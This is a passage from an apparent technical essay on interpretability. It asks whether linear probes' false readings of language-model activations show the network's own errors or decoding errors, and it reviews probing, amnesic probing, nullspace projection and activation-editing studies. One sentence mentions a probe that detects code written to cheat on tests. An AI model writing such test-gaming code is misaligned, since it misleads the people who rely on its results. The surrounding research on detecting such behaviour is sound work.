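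A network often answers correctly when the probe's reading is false. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested two older language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. They compared the models' direct answers with linear probes' judgments of whether a proposed answer was correct. The probes were more accurate in every case, by 0.7 to 20.6 percentage points. Yet on two of the three sets, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

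Most disagreements occurred where the probe or the model was unsure. Confident contradictions were common only on the third set, where the probes also made many errors. A weighted average of the two predictions beat the probe alone in four of six cases, which suggests that the two draw on partly different information. One reason may be that the probe read the model's state after the question and a proposed answer, while the direct answer came from the question alone. A fair test of a false reading should compare it with an answer the network computed from the activation the probe read.

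### How much agreement to expect by chance

Some inputs are hard for both the probe and the network, so their errors can coincide even if the probe doesn't track the network's value. In the invented test on 1,000 sums, the probe had 100 false readings and the network gave the wrong digit on 110. If these errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on 11 sums (100 × 110 / 1,000). They gave the same wrong digit on 60, which looks like strong evidence that the probe was reading the network's mistakes.

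Now suppose that all these errors fell on 200 sums with a borderline carry, and that each error was a dropped carry. The expected overlap would be 55 (100 × 110 / 200), and the wrong digits would match in every overlapping case. The difficulty of the sums would account for nearly all of the agreement.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) provides evidence that such overlap is common. It compared the errors of probes trained on different models and found that they were positively correlated in at least 89% of 498 combinations of dataset and model pair. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.28, slightly above the 0.25 for the models' own answers. A probe on one model has no access to another model's activations, so the overlap must come from something else. Mislabelling doesn't seem to explain it, since the correlation was 0.36 on a set of curated statements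 with almost no labelling mistakes.

Some of this overlap may still come from the networks. Models trained on similar text can acquire the same false beliefs, and probes that read those beliefs accurately would then share errors. To account for the overlap, a researcher could compare a probe's false readings with a baseline, the answers of a different network of similar accuracy. If the readings match the other network's answers as often as they match those of the network the probe was trained on, the agreement is poor evidence that the probe reads its own network's mistakes.

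### A model that always answers yes

A baseline is most clearly needed when a network always gives the same answer. Villuri and colleagues built 600 logic problems by combining 30 structures with 20 topics. Each problem gave some premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. They paired every valid conclusion with an invalid one that differed by a single change in meaning, such as a negation. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so it was right half the time.

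A linear probe on layer 18 did far better on structures it hadn't trained on. It ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one with a probability of 0.96, where guessing would give 0.5, and classified 90% of the conclusions correctly. The model's answer of YES matched the probe's reading when the probe misread an invalid conclusion as valid, and contradicted it when the probe misread a valid one as invalid. Neither the match nor the contradiction is evidence about what caused the misreading, because the model would have answered YES anyway.

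Villuri and colleagues got more out of the model by looking at the scores behind its answers. The logit margin is

m = score(YES) − score(NO)

and, if the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever m is above zero. Without any probe, the margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with a probability of 0.89. However, it was positive on every question, and its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. An invalid conclusion might have a margin of 4 standard deviations and a valid one a margin of 5. The difference is in the right direction, but both produce a YES.

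When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three diagnoses by comparing the probe's ranking with the margin's:

| Diagnosis | Probe's ranking | Margin's ranking | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Good | Good | Moving the cut-off between YES and NO |
| Misalignment | Good | Near chance | Only a method that uses the activations |
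| Absence | Poor | Poor | Neither of these |

For Qwen3-0.6B, the main fault was miscalibration. Villuri and colleagues chose a new cut-off using 29 of the 30 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. Changing the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the cut-off worked equally well and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to 81%, mainly by correcting the same miscalibration. The average margin moved almost exactly to zero, while the margin's ranking of the questions stayed similar.

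The pattern also held across 90 combinations of model and prompt wording. Accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), while ranking quality changed much less. There was also some misalignment, since the probe ranked conclusions better than the margin did, by 0.076 in the smallest model and 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters.

The probe probably did find an accurate operative value, in part. The margin varies with validity, so the later layers respond to some information about it, and most of the accuracy is lost when the scores are turned into a YES or a NO. This is a case where the network has a fairly accurate value and uses it badly. But 0.96 and 0.89 both measure agreement with the truth, and the probe and the later layers could reach that agreement using different information. Villuri and colleagues didn't test this by changing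 the activations.

The probe may also read something other than validity. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still ranked the conclusions with a score of 0.82, even though validity depends on the premises. The probe may have detected other differences between the conclusions, for example that negated sentences sound less plausible. When an invalid conclusion reused the words of the valid one with the roles swapped, the score was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them, so the probe relied much more on the logic in those cases.

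### False readings beside the answers of a better model

Qwen3-4B, a larger model in the same study, gave both YES and NO answers and got 93.2% of the questions right, so its answers can be compared with its probe's false readings. The probe was 95.0% accurate, which means it gave about 60 false readings. The model got 82 questions wrong, and the probe was right on 63.4% of those, so both were wrong on about 30.

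Half of the probe's false readings therefore coincided with the model's wrong answers. If the errors were independent, we would expect only about 4 to coincide. The excess is large, but it is far from enough to show that these 30 readings were accurate readings of a false state. With only two possible verdicts, a wrong reading and a wrong answer to the same question always match. And if both sets of errors fell entirely on the same 164 hard questions, we would expect an overlap of 30 by chance alone.

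The other 30 or so false readings accompanied correct answers, so they are more likely to be decoding errors. Only the model was wrong on 52 questions, and Villuri and colleagues conclude that access to the activations still recovers some errors. But the probe was trained on the true verdicts, so it may have learned to correct the model.

### A task with nothing to find

A method for finding hidden knowledge should also be able to show when there is none. Villuri and colleagues tested this with a maze task in which an ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows a list of moves, and the model classifies a proposed final position as right or wrong. Each wrong position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone did not reveal the answer. A probe given only the proposed positions scored exactly 0.50.

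Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to guessing, so the diagnosis was absence of the information. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70. The model seems to have partly worked out the shorter paths, but much of the information the probe could read did not reach the output scores in a usable form.

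This result is reassuring because the procedure that found a strong signal in the logic task did not produce a false one here. The diagnosis still depends on the probe. A low score for a linear probe means only that the probe could not decode a verdict. A more powerful probe might find one in another form, or it might compute the endpoint itself instead of reading it from the network.

### A correct value beside a wrong answer

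Other researchers have found correct values in a model's activations even when the model then answered wrongly. In one of Karim and colleagues' tasks, the prompt assigns a word to each of two keys, such as "apple" to KEY1, and asks for the value of KEY1 after some filler text. To make the task harder, they repeated the second key's word 12 times in the filler.

The model made two kinds of error. Sometimes its next token wasn't one of the roughly 50 candidate words, which gives little evidence of which value it had for the key. Other times it gave a wrong candidate. On the wrong-candidate trials with 256 tokens of filler, a linear probe on the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B recovered the correct word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

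The probe recovered the correct word only 8% of the time at the middle layer and 2% at the start. Karim and colleagues probed just the start, the middle layer and the final layer, so the word could have become readable anywhere in the second half of the network. With 512 tokens of filler, the final-layer probe's accuracy fell to 39%. In a harder task, where the prompt gave one key several values in turn and asked for the first, its accuracy was 35% with 256 tokens of filler and 12% with 512.

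The final layer is an unusual place for a probe to find the correct value when the network answers wrongly, because the network has almost nothing left to compute. A fixed set of weights turns the final activation into scores, and the network prints the word with the highest score. If that word is the operative value at this layer, the probe found something other than the operative value. Karim and colleagues describe the correct value as present but not used.

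"Not used" may be too strong, because the information that the probe read could have raised the correct word's score without lifting it above the competing word's. In a separate run, the correct word scored on average 1.8 below the best wrong candidate with 256 tokens of filler, and 7.3 below with 512. Those averages don't show whether that information contributed to the correct word's score. Knowing how often the correct word came second would help.

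The training data are also a problem, because the model answered only 20% of these questions correctly. Most of the probe's training examples therefore came from trials the model got wrong, and each was labeled with the correct word. The probe may have learned to pick out the word the model did not choose. If so, the activation must have contained something that distinguished the two words, but not necessarily a value that any later step could use.

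*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) reports a similar test on 16 models with an extra control. Each prompt paired eight names with eight actions, added some random tokens and asked for the action that went with one name. On trials where the model answered wrongly, the typical probe was right 29% of the time, compared with 12.5% for choosing at random among the eight actions. Probe accuracy on these trials ranged from roughly chance in the weakest models to 65% in OPT-1.3B.

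For the control, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list of pairs the same and changed only the name in the question. A probe that had only detected which actions were in the prompt, or which came last, would be right one time in eight. The probes did much better on average, so they were reading something specific to the question. The later layers might still ignore what the probes read. The researchers also caution that their figure is an average, so it can't be used to identify any single trial on which the model had the right value.

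They then used disagreement between the probe and the model to predict the model's errors. Disagreement weighted by the probe's confidence identified wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did, while the probe's confidence alone added almost nothing. This makes sense if the probe is often right when the model is wrong, because a confident reading is then little evidence about whether the model's answer is correct until the two are compared. But a simple measure of how widely the model spread its probability over the possible answers did nearly as well without a probe.

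### Information that was already in the input

In the studies above, the model might at least have worked out the correct value. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about sensor recordings from industrial robots, includes a case where the probe's success may not depend on the model's training. The paper trained linear probes on Qwen3-4B to detect whether a recording contained a fault, and also asked the model directly.

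| Method | Is there a fault? | Which of six faults? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained model | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Probe on an untrained copy | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Probe on simple statistics of the signal | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| The model's own answer | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The model classified every recording as anomalous, although only about 38% were. On its own, the gap between 0.83 and 0.37 looks like the result of the logic task, where the model's internal representation was accurate but the cut-off for its answers was badly placed. *FactoryBench* interprets this gap as a failure to report something that the model encodes.

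The controls make that interpretation doubtful. The probe did just as well on a copy of the network with random weights, and on a few averages and extremes computed from the signal without any network. The information was already in the input and passed through the network. Nothing here shows that training taught the network to represent whether there is a fault. It may have no such representation, in which case there is nothing for the probe to misread. The logit margin for the yes-or-no question is worth checking, because if it ranks faulty recordings above healthy ones, at least some of the information is affecting the output.

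The probe identified the type of fault no better from the trained network than from the untrained one, and the model's answers were slightly worse than guessing. If a probe reads "collision" for a recording with a loose screw, there is little reason to think the model made that mistake, even if the model happens to give the same answer.

### Correct and incorrect trials in the brain

Neuroscientists also compare decoding with behaviour. In the shape experiment mentioned earlier, by Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), decoding from the lateral occipital complex worked only on correct trials. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) consider the experiment an important advance on studies that stop at successful decoding. They describe the result as the decoder often making the same mistake as the participant.

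A match between the decoder's output and the person's specific wrong answer is stronger evidence of a misrepresentation than decoding that merely fails when the person is wrong. The shapes came from three categories. If this part of the brain represented the wrong category on an error trial, an accurate decoder should have returned the category that the person reported. If it had only a weak signal, or none, the decoder's output should have been close to a guess. Decoding that works only on correct trials is compatible with both explanations, so it does not favour a misrepresentation.

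de-Wit and colleagues think that even a close match with behaviour leaves the main question open. An experimenter can combine signals from the whole of a brain area, but it is unclear which other part of the brain could do so. They therefore distinguish what the experimenter can receive from what the rest of the cortex can. The primary visual cortex, for example, sends its output mainly to other visual areas and not to the ones that press a button. They would rather test which features of its activity predict activity in the areas that receive its signals. In a neural network, the equivalent would be to compare a probe's reading with the layers that follow it instead of waiting for the answer.

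They also describe patients whose behaviour, on its own, would mislead an observer. Researchers can reconstruct the map of the visual field in the visual cortex of one patient, DF, but she is severely impaired at judging where objects are relative to each other. An observer could read positions from the map that she doesn't manage to use, so her wrong answers would be poor evidence that the map was wrong.

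### What lies between the state and the answer

The same problem limits every comparison with a network's answers, because the later layers may add or remove errors. The 8-billion-parameter model that Villuri and colleagues tested gave 113 responses containing neither YES nor NO. It was 84.8% accurate when it answered freely, but applying a fitted cut-off to its logit margin gave 94.2% accuracy. Many of its failures therefore did not come from errors in evaluating the logic.

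In another condition, the answer options were the letters A and B instead of words such as YES and NO. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, with a score of 0.03. The model had evidently separated valid conclusions from invalid ones and then attached the wrong letter to each. If a probe on this model misread a valid conclusion as invalid, the wrong letter would seem to confirm the probe's reading, even though the model could have judged the conclusion correctly before choosing a letter.

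A right answer can mislead in the opposite direction, by making an accurate probe reading look like a decoding error. In the earlier example, one part of the activation holds a 5 for the hundreds digit and another part holds a 6. If the later layers use both but give more weight to the 6, the network correctly prints 605 even when the probe has accurately read the 5.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, show that what a probe reads from a network's state may not predict the network's answer. They gave five model versions from the Qwen and Llama families multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. Linear probes distinguished the altered problems from the originals almost perfectly, with ranking scores above 0.98. But the same probes could not predict which of the altered problems would change the model's final answer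 from right to wrong, scoring between 0.47 and 0.53.

These results don't show that the models ignored the corrupted step. The probes gave nearly every altered problem a high score, so the scores could do little to distinguish the problems on which the model recovered from those on which it didn't. None of the models solved more than 31% of the unaltered problems, so there were few correct answers for the corruption to make wrong. Goel and colleagues claim only that the corruption is decodable. They say that finding out whether the models use what the probes read would require changing the activations.

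## Removing the information the probe reads

A direct way to test Harding's criterion of use, whether a network uses the information a probe reads, is to delete that information from the activation, run the remaining layers and compare the network's answers with and without the deletion.

Removing the information a probe reads is better at showing that a false reading was irrelevant than at showing that it was the network's own error. Suppose a probe reads 5 for the hundreds digit of 347 + 258, where the true digit is 6, and researchers delete everything the probe reads from the activations at that layer. If the network still adds as well as before, its later layers probably didn't need that information, and the false 5 is no evidence that they used a 5. If the network now gets most sums wrong, the later layers needed something that the removal deleted. They may have been using a 5, but the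 removal can't confirm this because it would delete a 5 and a 6 alike.

### Information that a task never required

Researchers first tried removing information because probes kept finding information that networks didn't need. In the experiment mentioned earlier from *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one case they included only past-tense sentences, which made tense useless for the task, but probes could still detect it.

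Probes still read tense from these networks with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 80% to 83% on networks trained on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs. Results were similar when probes read whether a sentence's subject or object was singular. Much of this information came from the networks' starting word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a different task. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to between 61% and 71%, still above chance.

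Ravichander and colleagues found the same effect in an artificial task without natural language. The networks had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the c well above chance, though it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks did the task equally well but kept less information about the c.

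A false reading of tense from one of these networks is poor evidence of a misrepresentation, because nothing in training required the network to use tense. But a network can respond to things that its task doesn't require. The present tense would be new to a network trained only on past-tense sentences and might affect its answer, so an intervention is needed to find out whether it does.

### Projecting out the probe's directions

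Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed a removal method called iterative nullspace projection. They wanted to delete sensitive information, such as gender, so that later decisions couldn't depend on it. For a property with two values, the method works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the property. Its weights form a vector, w.
2. Subtract from every activation the part that lies along w: h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.
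3. Train a new probe on the edited activations and repeat, until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

For example, if w = (1, 1) and h = (3, 1), then w·h is 4 and w·w is 2, so h′ = (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1), and w·h′ is zero. The same happens for every other activation, so the first probe gives all inputs the same score and is useless. The vectors that a probe scores as zero make up its nullspace. The repetition is necessary because several directions may each carry part of the information. When a property has more than two values, each round removes several directions.

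Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on word vectors. Before the removal, a linear classifier perfectly separated words associated with men from words associated with women. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than chance, but a classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. The method had kept linear probes from reading gender without deleting it, so the later layers of a network, which are not limited to linear functions, could still use it.

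Thirty-five rounds of projection may also remove more information than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the similarities between other words less.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used nullspace projection to study which properties BERT relies on to predict words. They removed a property from BERT's last layer, passed the edited activations to the part that chooses a word, and measured how much accuracy fell.

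They added two controls. The first removed the same number of random directions, because any large deletion might do harm. The second gave the true labels back to the network and retrained its final step. They took a recovery in accuracy as evidence that losing the property was enough to explain the damage.

The table gives their results for text in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. All numbers except the directions are percentages.

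| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Basic part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
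| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes decoded where phrases start and end with about 84% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common label, but removing this information made BERT's predictions very slightly better. If a probe at this layer misidentifies the start of a phrase, that error is therefore unlikely to explain why BERT predicted a wrong word. The clearest evidence that BERT uses a property is for basic part of speech. Removing it lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions.

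Elazar and colleagues concluded that a probe's accuracy on a property isn't correlated with the property's importance to the task (the rank correlation was about 0.09). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a probe can accurately decode information the rest of the network doesn't need.

Elazar and colleagues' claim that BERT needs grammatical relations is weaker. Activations in this version of BERT have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions deletes nearly everything, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. When the word to be predicted was hidden, accuracy was 4.67% after either removal. By their own rule, this result is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

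The average can also conceal large differences between inputs. When the word was hidden, removing information about its basic part of speech cut accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. A false part-of-speech reading is therefore a more plausible cause of error when the missing word is a determiner.

### When unchanged answers hide real use

An unchanged answer shows that the property was unnecessary, but only if the researchers removed it completely and the network couldn't recover it. In the addition example, researchers might delete the hundreds digit at one layer while both numbers being added remain in the activations. If the later layers can redo the sum, the network will still print 605 and appear never to have used the digit.

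Elazar and colleagues found signs of this kind of recovery in BERT. They removed information about basic part of speech from one layer, let the remaining layers run, and trained new probes on them. When they removed it from one of the first seven layers and the words were visible, the new probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than probes on the unedited network. For later layers, the loss was 17 to 46 points. The layers after the removal had made the property readable again, perhaps from nonlinear traces that the projection had left.

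Later layers may recover a property after it has been removed from an earlier one. Researchers can check for this by training a new probe on the later layers, as Elazar and colleagues did. If that probe can read the property, the network may still be using it, even if its answer didn't change after the removal. Failing to read the property doesn't rule out recovery, because the later layers may represent it in a form that the new probe can't read.

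The network may also have finished using the property before the layer that researchers edit, so a null result applies only to the computation after the edit. In BERT, removing information about phrase boundaries from the last layer had almost no effect, but removing it from the middle layers reduced accuracy somewhat when the words were hidden.

### When removal damages something else

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the network uses a property when the removal has damaged something else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even under very favourable conditions. In their setting, the activation stores the property and the information the task needs in separate entries, and a linear probe could read the property perfectly from its entries.

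A probe may still give weight to the task's entries, because common training methods tend towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. If the task information happens to correlate with the property for the examples nearest the boundary, using it widens the gap, even when it doesn't make the probe more accurate.

Take an invented activation with two entries, (m, p). The network answers yes when m is above zero, and it ignores p. The property is p, which is always 1 or −1, while m lies strictly between −1 and 1. A probe with w = (1, 1) computes m + p, which always has the same sign as p, so the probe is never wrong. But projecting out its direction changes the first entry from m to

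m′ = (m − p) / 2

If m is 0.5 and p is 1, the new entry m′ is −0.25, and the network's answer changes from yes to no. m′ is negative whenever p is 1 and positive whenever p is −1, so the network's answer now depends entirely on a property it ignored before the edit.

A researcher who saw accuracy fall would conclude that the network had been using p. Kumar and colleagues say amnesic probing has this problem. Further rounds of removal don't undo the damage, because in the example a second probe could still read p from the edited activation, so the method would remove the one remaining direction and leave (0, 0). In experiments on three real text datasets and one artificial task, Kumar and colleagues found that projection removed more of the task information as its correlation with the property grew, until the classifier was only guessing.

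Neither of Elazar and colleagues' controls fully rules this out. Random directions are less likely than a slanted probe to line up with the task information. Giving the labels back can also mislead. After the first round in the example, a retrained final step that receives p could compute m as 2m′ + p and restore the original accuracy. The removal would then appear to have deleted only the property, and the network would appear to have needed it.

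A sudden drop in accuracy after removal is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially when the property and the right answer are correlated. Researchers can reduce the problem by training the probe on data in which the two are independent.

### Measuring how well a removal worked

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed measuring both kinds of failure by an edit's completeness and selectivity. Completeness is how thoroughly the edit changes the property it targets, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. They measured both with validation probes, which they trained on different data from the data used to train the probes that guide the edit.

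After a perfect removal, a validation probe should give every possible value the same probability. For a property with k values, completeness is

1 − k/(k − 1) × d(after, uniform)

where d is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the validation probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 and "plural" 0.1, then d is 0.4 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Selectivity compares the validation probe's probabilities for another property before and after the edit:

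1 − d(after, before) / d_max

where d_max is the largest change possible. If those probabilities move from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, then d is 0.2, d_max is 0.8 and selectivity is 0.75.

Unlike Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which describes a probe, this selectivity describes an edit. A probe could score very well on their measure and still have a slanted direction whose removal damages other information.

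Canby and colleagues tested several methods on BERT's choice of verb forms in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ... the door". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the other property was the grammatical number of the nearer noun, "keys". At the last layer, nullspace projection and a newer removal method both had a selectivity of 0.78, but their completeness was only 0.33 and 0.30, respectively. Methods that changed the target property's value instead of deleting it had a completeness of 0.73 to 1.00.

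The low completeness may partly be due to how it was measured. Every version of the sentence has either one boy or several, so removing that information produces an activation unlike any the validation probe trained on. Canby and colleagues think this is probably why removal scored so badly. The edited activation is also unlike any that BERT's later layers received in training, and BERT's answer may change for that reason alone.

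Validation probes also bring back the problem removal was meant to help solve. Canby and colleagues say that a validation probe should decode the value the network encodes, even when that value is wrong, but they train theirs on true labels. This makes little difference for BERT, which chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time. It would matter a lot for the sums Sun and colleagues studied, because Gemma 2 2B got about half of them wrong. With a validation probe trained on true digits, an edit might appear to have deleted the digit when the network's own wrong digit was still there.

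### Removing parts of a truth probe

Removing a probe's whole direction does not separate the different parts of the information it reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instead asked which of those parts the network uses. They studied a probe on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct that reads whether a statement is true. They prompted the model to label simple factual statements True or False, and to answer incorrectly.

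They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features, of which only a few are active for any input. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, the probe's score is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

They ranked the 16,384 features once by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe, and once by how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the model's logit margin between True and False. The two rankings had only 12 of their top 100 features in common.

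Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted sets of features from the activation and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing features near the top of both rankings changed 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing the same number of features that only the probe weighted highly changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features mainly affected the probe's reading, which shifted by 24%, compared with 5% when they removed the shared features.

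An edit can also change answers by breaking the model. The researchers therefore interpreted a result only if the model still replied True or False, which it always did. This coherence check is fairly lenient, because a damaged model could still pick one of two words. The sizes of the edits give a better reason to trust the result. Removing the shared features changed about twice as many answers as removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe, even though the shared features accounted for only 5.7% of the activation's length and the probe-aligned ones for 13.9%. The random control is less informative, because most features are inactive on any given input and subtracting an inactive feature does nothing.

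The contrast was smaller when they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The shared features then changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only ones 8.5%, so some probe-only features probably do affect the answer. Selecting features by both how active they are and how well they align with the probe changed more answers, 17.6% with 16 features. The probe's weights were a useful guide to what the model uses only when combined with how active the features were.

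The changed answers lowered the model's accuracy from 40% to 33%. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from True to False and 4 from False to True. This imbalance is partly due to the model having originally answered True to 710 of the statements, but the True answers also changed at a higher rate, 12% compared with 4% of the False ones. The shared features seem to push the model towards saying True rather than record whether a statement is true. So if the probe calls a true statement false, we can't conclude that the model misjudged the statement just because some of the probe's features affect the model's answer.

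A researcher could extend the method by calculating how much each feature contributed to one false reading. The reading would be more likely to be a decoding error if the probe-only features pushed it over the boundary, and more likely to reflect something the model acts on if the shared features did.

Removing the probe's entire direction changed only 18% of answers. The direction may still have affected the other 82%, because an edit can reduce the margin between True and False without reversing it. Features can also cancel each other out. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the shared features, the share of changed answers rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126, because the last ones removed pushed answers the opposite way. Testing only the largest set would have badly underestimated how much the model used these features.

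The method also requires the sparse autoencoder to preserve the information the probe reads. For a second probe, which detected code written to cheat on tests, the autoencoder's reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's score. Removing features then had almost no effect on the probe's reading of the real activation, so Tiwari and colleagues did not treat the result as evidence about the model.

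### When the probe cannot find the value

Researchers who use a probe to decide what to remove can delete only what the probe finds. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) reports cases in which a model could produce an answer that probes failed to read. Nadaf made function vectors by averaging a model's activations on prompts with 15 worked examples of a task and subtracting the average on prompts without examples. Adding such a vector to an activation can make the model do the task, such as naming a country's capital, without any examples in the prompt.

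He compared this with the logit lens, which applies the model's own final step to an earlier activation and so acts as a probe that needs no training. A reading counted as correct if the right token was among the ten with the highest scores. He tested 12 tasks on each of six models and set the threshold for success at 10% accuracy for both methods. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the function vector worked and the logit lens failed at every layer, while the reverse happened in 3. One of the 10 was naming capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where the vector produced the right capital 88% of the time and the logit lens found it at most 5.6% of the time at any layer.

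Nadaf then trained probes with a hidden layer and compared each one with a control with shuffled labels, following Hewitt and Liang. A probe passed only if its top-ten accuracy was at least 10% and beat the control by at least 5 points. Probes passed in 5 of the 10 combinations. The clearest case was naming a word's first letter in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, where the logit lens reached 8%, the probe 91% and its control 35%. With the function vector added, the model named the letter correctly every time. The information was in the activation and the model could do the task, so the logit lens's false readings were decoding errors rather than errors by the network.

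Every probe he tried failed in the other 5 combinations, but these failures are harder to interpret. Three of the combinations involve the colour of an object. There are so few colours that the control, with its shuffled labels, scored between 88% and 99%. In one case it scored 98.5%, so no probe could have beaten it by 5 points. The test had little or no chance of finding the colour in these models, even if it was there.

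The probes also read activations from before the function vector was added, when the model may not yet have computed the answer. If it hadn't, a probe's failure was not a decoding error, because there was no answer to decode. The answer was probably absent for two of the five combinations, object colours and synonyms in Mistral 7B Instruct. After Nadaf added the vector, the logit lens decoded the right colour 92% of the time, and its accuracy on synonyms rose by as much as 61 points.

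## Replacing the value the probe reads

Replacing the digit a probe reads can show which digit the later layers were using, which removal can't do because it deletes a 5 and a 6 alike. Suppose a probe on a middle layer reads 5 as the hundreds digit of 347 + 258, and the network prints 505. Researchers then edit the activation until the probe reads 6, the correct digit. If the later layers were using a 5, the network should now print 605. If the activation already held a 6 that a later layer lost, the network should still print 505.

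### Correcting a false reading

When a probe computes a single weighted sum, w·h, the smallest edit that gives it a chosen score t is

h′ = h + ((t − w·h) / (w·w)) w

With w = (1, 1) and h = (3, 1), the score is 4. The edit lowers it to −2 by subtracting 3 from each entry of h, which gives (0, −2).

For other probes, Harding describes edits that use the probe's loss. Researchers calculate how the loss for the true label would change with each entry of the activation, take a small step that lowers it, and repeat. If the probe keeps a separate total for each digit, each step mostly adds the weights for 6 and subtracts the weights for 5. To protect other properties, Harding suggests adding a penalty for every other reading that moves:

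total loss = loss for the true value of Z + Σ λ_Y × (loss for the original reading of Y)

Here Y might be the units digit, and λ_Y sets how much weight it gets. The edit is still based on the probe, so it may change something that the probe reads but the network doesn't use.

The network's answers should improve in the way the true value implies. Correcting the hundreds digit to 6 should produce 605, not 615. If the prompt asks whether the sum is more than 550, the same correction should change the answer from no to yes, but if it asks whether the sum is odd, the answer should stay the same. An edit that only made the network more likely to print a 6 would fail these checks.

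The table gives the predictions when the probe reads 5 and researchers edit the activation until it reads 6.

| Situation at the probe's layer | Operative value | Printed before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation, correctly read | 5 | 505 | 605 |
| Decoding error, and the later layers work properly | 6 | 605 | 605 |
| Decoding error, and a later layer loses the 6 | 6 | 505 | 505 |
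| Misrepresentation, but the probe reads an unused copy of the digit | 5 | 505 | 505 |
| Misrepresentation, but a backup route repeats the mistake | 5 | 505 | 505 |
| Misrepresentation, but the edit produces no usable 6 | 5 | 505 | 505 or another wrong answer |

A corrected answer is evidence of a misrepresentation rather than a decoding error, but if the answer stays 505, the cause could be either a decoding error or a misrepresentation that the edit failed to correct.

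A repaired answer isn't conclusive either. The activation may already have represented 6, but too weakly to carry through the later layers, and the edit may have strengthened it. Researchers can check this on sums where the probe already reads 6 but the network prints a 5. If shifting the activation further towards 6 repairs those answers too, the edit may be boosting the answer instead of correcting a false value.

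### Controls for the edit

Researchers can measure how often an edit works by writing a wrong value into a state that the probe reads correctly. In 346 + 257 = 603, for example, the tens column also comes to exactly ten. If the probe reads 6 for the hundreds digit and the network prints 603, they can edit the state so that the probe reads 8 and check whether the network prints 803. If it usually does in such tests, the edit changes something that the later layers use.

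The higher the edit's success rate, the more strongly an unchanged answer suggests a decoding error. Another invented test has 100 sums in which the probe reads the same wrong digit that the network prints. In 60 of them the network has misrepresented the digit, and in 40 the probe has misread a correct digit that a later layer then loses. If the edit works on 90% of the misrepresented digits, it will repair 54 answers and leave 46 unchanged, and 40 of those 46, or 87%, will be decoding errors. If it works on only 45%, it will repair 27 and leave 73 unchanged, and only 55% of those will be decoding errors.

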